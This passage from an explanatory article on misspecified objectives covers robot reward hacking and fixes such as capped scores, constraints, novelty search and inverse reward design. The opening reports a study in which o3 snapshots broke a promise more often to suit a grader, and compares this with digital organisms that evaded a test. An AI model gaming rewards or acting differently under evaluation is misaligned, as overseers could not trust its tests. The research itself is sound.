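The post's simulations show the same pattern, and more varied training is needed when reasoning about reward is rarer at the start. The simulations contain no trained language models, and the pattern depends on reasoning about reward being the better strategy initially. The post notes that even unlimited training need not produce reward-seeking, since a look-up table of good actions would earn just as much reward.

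Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested the question on real models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took snapshots from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each snapshot and trained them further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that prefers completing the task. The researchers used documents rather than an instruction in the prompt because a capable model might take the instruction for a test and answer accordingly.

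Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding evaluations, the snapshots also increasingly followed the grader's style preferences, such as which quotation marks to use, though the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the snapshots' preferences changed little over training. In a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, training on reward hacking raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

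These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that reward only shapes habits and plays no part in what a model takes into account. But they do not show that the model values reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, including one that wants approval for some further purpose. Turner's stricter definition requires a reliable preference for the reward signal over the task. Snapshots without safety training also do not represent the models that companies release.

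### Passing a test without recognising it

A late o3 snapshot changes its behaviour according to what it has read about its grader. Ofria's digital organisms evolved to stop copying during a test, without reading or understanding anything. Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates, and he used the test to remove fast copiers and keep faster copying out of the experiment. Copying rates held steady for a while, then rose as the descendants of mutants that had passed the test copied quickly everywhere else.

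After Ofria randomised the test's inputs, some organisms still passed by performing speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. Suppose that a task doubles an organism's copying speed and that the organism performs it half the time. The organism has a 50% chance of being deleted, but if it survives, it copies at 1.5 times its parent's speed on average. In the time the parent's line takes to double three times, from 1 to 8, the surviving line grows to about 23. Counting the half of cases in which Ofria deletes the organism, the average is about 11, which is still more than 8. According to Lehman and colleagues, he solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

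These organisms did not need to represent the test, Ofria or deletion, because selection kept the programs whose responses passed the test. So if a large model behaves better under evaluation than in use, that difference alone does not prove that the model knows it is being evaluated. A model that lacks this knowledge could still evade a test, as the organisms did.

The robot cases suggest that a larger system can also exploit a faulty reward without bad intentions, or any intentions. The Khepera, the Wankelmut agents and Ofria's organisms had no representation of what anyone wanted, but optimisation still found behaviours that their scores and tests allowed. That process does not depend on the candidates being simple.

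Correcting the score, simulator and tests does not work as easily for a large model as for a simple robot controller. When a controller has only two gains, these corrections leave little room for anything else to go wrong, and a formula gives the corridor width at which problems start. A large model could pass the same corrected tests after learning the equivalent of "run to the right". Robots also provide no evidence on whether such a model will come to seek reward, because most of their controllers never received the score and none were trained on text about graders. Researchers have to test that on the models themselves, by moving the coin or by changing what the model believes about its grader.

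## Detecting and repairing a bad objective

Engineers can seldom detect a flaw in the score, simulator or test from the fitness curve, because fitness also rises when a controller exploits the flaw.

### Signs that a score is wrong

The easiest check is to watch the best candidates. A video revealed the flying robot in Tsukuba, and Krcah saw at once that his record jumpers were kicking their feet into the air. Watching is less useful for finding rare faults, such as the drone collisions that appeared only in repeated simulations.

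Another check is to measure something the score leaves out. Distance travelled showed that the evolved PyBullet robots were standing still, and the intrusion ratio showed what EvoNav's robots gave up for shorter paths. Such a measure is most informative if the engineer chooses it before the run and keeps it out of selection, so the search cannot optimise it directly.

Testing a robot in new environments can also reveal a fault. Lehman notes that evolutionary robotics experiments often test a robot only in the situations it evolved in, and suggests using evolution to generate varied test scenarios. But the engineer has to judge the new runs by something other than the old score, which can make a fault look like excellent generalisation. For example, if the line is 20 m long instead of 10 m, the parked robot's score with a clearance weight of 2 rises from 12 to 22.

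A score above a known optimum is strong evidence of a fault. A robot with a top speed of 0.5 m/s cannot cover more than 5 m in ten seconds, so a recorded distance of 8 m means the simulator or the measurement is wrong. In the Wankelmut experiment, evolved agents outscored a program that solved the task perfectly, which suggested a fault in the fitness formula. Beating an ordinary hand-written controller is weaker evidence, since evolution may have found a better one.

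### Reward functions that prefer a crash to a parked car

An engineer can also examine the objective's formula before training. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) propose eight sanity checks and apply them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They examined ten in detail, usually after writing to the publications' authors for missing information. Failing any of the first four checks indicates a flaw in the reward, while failing any of the other four is only a warning.

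| Check | What to look for | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to drive, with no guarantee that they preserve the goal | 13 of 19 used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| Order of preference | A worse trip that scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | How many crashes the reward accepts per successful trip | All 9 accepted too many |
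| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour that the reward encourages | Nothing catastrophic, but one racing car kept to the middle of the track at the cost of speed |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that the reward ignores, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Outcomes that the reward counts twice | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Adjusting the reward until the agent performs well | All 8 whose authors described their process |
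| Incomplete description | Missing details of the reward or the task | 9 of 10 |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking place. Nine of the ten rewards allowed the comparison. One of them came from the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator, and is

reward = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

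Here Δ is the change since the last step in progress along the route in metres (d), speed in km/h (v), collision damage from 0 to 1 (c), and the shares of the car that overlap the pavement (s) and the opposite lane (o). On a 1 km trip at 60 km/h, a car that crashes halfway after swerving fully into the other lane scores 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2, or about 501 points. A parked car scores 0 and a successful one scores 1,003. The penalty for total damage equals the reward for moving forward 0.02 mm.

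A car that could always finish its trip would still score highest under this reward. The wrong order matters when driving carries some risk, so the third check asks how much risk the reward accepts. Another of the nine, for crossing an intersection, gives −10.1 for a crash, −1 for waiting until time runs out and 0.8 for success. If p is the chance of success, driving and waiting are equally good when

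0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 0.835. The reward therefore favours driving as soon as the car completes a little over five crossings for each crash. The strictest of the nine rewards accepts a crash about every kilometre. By a rough estimate from Knox and colleagues, that is 2,000 times as often as drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 crash in the United States.

These figures depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, but the gaps are large enough to remain under other reasonable assumptions. One of the seven reward functions that favoured a crash was for a racing game, where real safety standards do not apply.

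Knox and colleagues discuss the objection that a beginner may learn never to move if the crash penalty is heavy. For the CARLA reward to favour driving only when crashes are rarer than one per 100,000 km, the penalty for total damage would have to be about 100 million points. A learner that crashes on most trips would then score best by staying parked. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as driving improves.

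Comparing the same three cases reveals the fault on the line. With a clearance weight of 2, a robot that hits the wall scores −1, one that arrives scores about 2, and the parked one scores 12. This formula therefore ranks parking above arriving, which is a different fault from that of the car rewards, where crashing ranks above parking.

### Repairing the parked robot

The parked robot wins because the formula keeps paying for clearance long after the robot is safe. The engineer can keep the weight of 2 and count clearance only up to 1 m:

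fitness = 2 × min(p, 1) − (p − 1)

All four robots stop at least 1 m from the wall, so each earns the full 2 points for clearance and the formula becomes 3 − p.

| Clearance p | Distance from goal | Old score | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 m | 0.1 m | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 1.2 m | 0.2 m | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 11 m | 10 m | 12 | −8 |

The robot nearest the goal now wins. This repair is suitable only if 1 m is safe and further clearance has no value. The goal must also be at least 1 m from the wall. If the cap were 1.5 m, the robot that stops half a metre short of the goal would win.

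With the cap, a parked robot can earn at most 2 points for clearance, and it loses a point for each metre to the goal. So in any room where the start is more than 2 m from the goal, parking at the start can't score higher than arriving without a collision, however the obstacles are arranged.

A robot can still score higher by stopping on the way to the goal. Suppose the goal is 0.3 m beyond a doorway that leaves 0.3 m of clearance on each side. A robot that goes through scores 0.6, but one that stops 0.95 m before the doorway, with almost 1 m of clearance and 1.25 m from the goal, scores about 0.74. On the empty line, a robot with no repulsion gets the highest repaired score, so the tests still need an obstacle in the robot's path.

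### Limits in place of weights

Constraints extend the idea behind the cap. The engineer optimises one quantity and sets limits on the others, so extra safety can't make up for lost progress. On the line, the engineer could minimise the distance to the goal while requiring 1.15 m of clearance. This excludes the robot at 1.1 m, and the one at 1.2 m wins. A badly chosen limit also misspecifies the objective. If it is 1.5 m, the winner stops half a metre short of the goal. A parked robot satisfies every limit if they all concern safety and nothing rewards arrival.

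An evolutionary algorithm can build a limit into its ranking by placing every robot that respects the limit above every robot that breaks it, and ordering the offenders by how badly they break it. Reinforcement learners often use the Lagrangian method, which subtracts a penalty with an adjustable weight λ:

maximise R − λ(C − b)

where R is the reward, C is the cost and b is the limit. After each round of training, the algorithm changes λ by a small multiple of C − b but never lets it fall below zero. With a multiple of 0.001 and a limit of 60 joules, a robot that uses 100 joules raises λ by 0.04, and one that uses 50 lowers it by 0.01. The engineer chooses a limit in physical units and the algorithm looks for the weight.

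In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on BRUCE, a walking humanoid 70 cm tall. They first tried to save energy with an ordinary penalty in PPO, using nine weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Small weights saved little energy, large ones made the robot fall, and none gave a satisfactory trade-off. With a limit of 60 joules per 24-second episode, the constrained version's energy use settled at the limit and the robot kept walking. They report that it used about 2.3 times less energy than the PPO version. One likely reason is that λ starts at zero, so the robot can begin learning to walk before the energy penalty becomes large. Knox and colleagues' growing crash penalty uses the same idea.

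The engineers still had many choices to make. The reward kept twelve weighted terms, including body height and the time each foot spends in the air. The energy limit had to rise with walking speed, and each search for a limit took around four hours. Training also became less stable as they added constraints, so they kept only two, one for energy and one for symmetrical movement.

Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, removed the reward altogether. Their robot, Tachyon 3, has six telescopic legs with wheels and had to stand up from random poses. Five hand-written rewards failed to get it upright in simulation. A version with limits only on the final pose and on falling succeeded. The researchers then added further limits one at a time and averaged ten runs for each version:

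| Limits | Body touches floor | Peak joint speed | Final roll angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final pose, no falling | 0.5% | 3.0 rad/s | 3.9° |
| + no body contact | 0.1% | 8.9 rad/s | 6.9° |
| + joint speed below 2 rad/s | 1.0% | 1.1 rad/s | 3.8° |
| + level body at the end | 0.6% | 1.7 rad/s | 0.06° |

Forbidding contact with the floor nearly tripled peak joint speed, and limiting the speed increased contact. The final version did not meet the zero-contact limit exactly, but the real robot stood up from all 19 test poses. Ishihara and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits tasks with a clear standard of "enough", and that walking as fast as possible would still need a reward.

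The choice of algorithm matters as well. PPO-Lagrangian, which worked best for BRUCE, failed to learn Tachyon's task. It also failed to balance a simulated pendulum when the limit applied only at the last time step, as several of Tachyon's limits did.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) trained a two-legged robot called Bolt with another method, which caps the probability of breaking each limit. Breaking a limit can end the training episode, and the robot then loses all the reward it could still have earned. This works only if rewards are never negative, as was the case for Bolt. A robot that lost a point at every step would gain by breaking a limit early.

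*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) presents constraints as a remedy for ordinary reinforcement learning, which can't guarantee that a walking robot will stay upright or within its physical limits during or after learning. Tachyon's remaining contact with the floor shows that constraints of the kinds used on BRUCE, Tachyon and Bolt don't prevent every violation either. In *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) add a model-based controller that applies both strict and flexible limits, which engineers can set during training or later. They tested it on a six-legged robot on stairs and snowy slopes. Such a controller can prevent excessive torque or colliding joints, but it wouldn't prevent a robot from staying parked.

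### Choosing from a set of trade-offs

A multi-objective search leaves the choice between progress and safety until after the run, and on the line the set it returns still includes the parked robot. An engineer can then discard every robot that stops more than 0.25 m from the goal and pick the remaining one with the most clearance, which stops 0.2 m short. This lets the engineer set the distance limit after seeing how much clearance it would give up.

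The method becomes less selective as the number of objectives grows. If two random candidates differ independently on each of m measures, one dominates the other with probability 2/2ᵐ. That is 50 per cent for two measures but about 3 per cent for six, the number of factors in the drone fitness. Most candidates then survive, leaving the engineer a large set to sort through. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) also notes that adding objectives can make a search harder, although progress on one sometimes gets a population past a dead end in another.

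### Searching without the objective

Lehman and Stanley's own proposal is *novelty search*, which ignores the objective during selection. The engineer first decides how to describe a behaviour, for example by where the robot finishes in a maze. The algorithm then runs each controller and measures how far its behaviour lies from the k most similar ones found so far. *NOVELEAT* gives the formula as

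novelty = (1/k) × (sum of distances to the k nearest behaviours)

Controllers with high novelty have offspring, and the search stops when one of them happens to solve the task.

Novelty search helps when the route to the goal first leads away from it. Suppose three robots finish in a row, 0.1 m apart, in a dead end close to the goal, while a fourth finishes in an open corridor 5 m from the nearest of them. With k = 2, the three have novelty scores between 0.1 and 0.15, and the fourth scores 5.05. A distance-based fitness function would favour the robots in the dead end, but novelty search favours the one in the corridor, which may lead round to the goal.

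Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with an ordinary objective-based search on a deceptive maze and a simulated two-legged walker. Novelty search needed significantly fewer evaluations to solve the maze, and its walkers went significantly further. They conclude that pursuing an objective can prevent a search from reaching it, but they write that novelty search is "not a panacea". *NOVELEAT* names large search spaces as a weakness of novelty search.

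Their results concern search failures, but novelty search does not repair a score that ranks a failure first. On the line, it would tend to collect robots that stop at many different distances from the goal. If the engineer then picked the winner with the old formula and a weight of 2, the parked robot would win again. Behaviour that exploits a simulator bug can also look very novel. For example, the humanoid that slid along on its hips came from a search for varied gaits.

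### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse reward design* treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, and trusts it mainly in the situations the designer had in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that a designer tends to choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the training environment. If w is a possible true reward and v is the written one, then

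probability of writing v, given w ∝ exp(β × average true reward from optimising v in training)

where β expresses how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule turns this round to give a probability for each possible true reward. Rewards that lead to the same behaviour in training come out about equally likely, even if they differ greatly elsewhere.

Their example is a robot that must reach a target over dirt and grass. Its designer never thought of lava, so training contains none, and the written reward provides no evidence about how bad lava is. Suppose each step scores −1 and a lava cell might add −10, 0 or 10 points, all equally likely. A direct route takes four steps and crosses one lava cell, while a detour takes eight steps and avoids lava. On average the direct route scores −4 and the detour −8, so a robot that maximises the average drives into the lava. If it compares the worst cases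 instead, the scores are −14 and −8, and it takes the detour.

The researchers tested this in simulated grid worlds in which 5 per cent of the test cells were lava. In the simplest versions, the robot reliably avoided the lava. In another version, two sensors agreed about every cell in training but disagreed about lava, which one of them identified as the target. The robot went to the cell that both sensors identified as the target. The method did less well when the robot perceived the terrain only through a classifier that had not been trained on lava. The behaviours considered during inference were plans based on the classifier's output, which is not a linear function of the raw sensor readings. The inference therefore had to find a linear reward that matched these plans and also estimate its uncertainty.

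Worst-case planning needs a reference point, since rewards only have meaning relative to one another. The line shows how much this matters. Suppose the engineer chose the weight of 2 in the cluttered room, where every clearance weight c below 4 makes the robot drive to the goal. The room then provides little evidence about which weight between 0 and 4 the engineer really meant. On the line, arriving scores c and parking scores 11c − 10. The worst cases are:

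| Score measured relative to | Arriving | Parking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −10 | Arrive |
| Staying at the start | −30 | 0 | Park |
| The successful trip in the cluttered room | −2 | −10 | Arrive |

In preliminary tests by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the third kind of reference point, behaviour in the training environment, worked best. They note that the second kind keeps a very uncertain robot where it is. An evolutionary algorithm could use the same idea by scoring each genome on its worst result across the plausible weights, much as the Wankelmut researchers took the minimum over two rows.

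One drawback of this method is that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold. The researchers also assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can measure, and the method has to solve a planning problem for each reward it considers. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be more useful than caution alone. Lehman suggests that an evolved robot could likewise ask a person, or switch to a controller known to be safe, when it meets an unfamiliar situation.

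Recent work on robots that learn rewards from people continues in this direction. *GIFT* (2026) aims to take rewards that explain a person's demonstrations but miss the broader intention behind them, and adapt them to new situations without retraining. The robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) looks for features that its teaching data left undetermined and asks about them. For the robot on the line, it would be useful to ask whether the engineer prefers the robot that arrives or the one with 11 m of clearance. A single answer would rule out most of the weights between 0 and 4.

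### Patching one exploit at a time

Most evolutionary roboticists use none of these methods. When they see an exploit, they change the formula or the test and run the search again. This is reasonable when trials are quick and harmless and failures are easy to see. Sims could see his creatures falling over, and his remedy took only a few seconds of simulation. Lehman writes that reward hacking in simulation does little harm beyond wasted time and effort.

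Each of these conditions can fail to hold. Each run of the drone search took days on a supercomputer, so five patches could take weeks. When evolution runs on physical robots, a robot following a bad formula can damage itself or its surroundings before anyone corrects the formula. A rare collision may also not appear in the video the engineer watches before deciding to stop patching.

Each patch is also a new proxy. Tachyon's limit on body contact worked, but it also made the legs swing dangerously fast. The researchers were measuring joint speed, so they could see the problem and add another limit. Patching is much less safe when nobody measures its side effects.

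Knox and colleagues add that repeated adjustment can overfit a reward to one learning algorithm and one length of training. They suspect that designers often train the final agent for longer than the agents used to tune the reward, which gives it more time to find exploits. They accept trial and error when a designer adjusts shaping rewards that are separate from the true reward, or changes the true reward because a robot's behaviour shows that this reward measured the wrong thing. Changing the true reward only because the robot then learns better redefines the task to suit the learner.

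An engineer can make patching safer by recording every exploit and scoring each one with the new formula before starting another run. For the line, this takes a few sums. The check protects only against exploits already seen. Krcah's second measure would have passed it, because the motionless tower scored zero and no creature had yet kicked its foot into the air.
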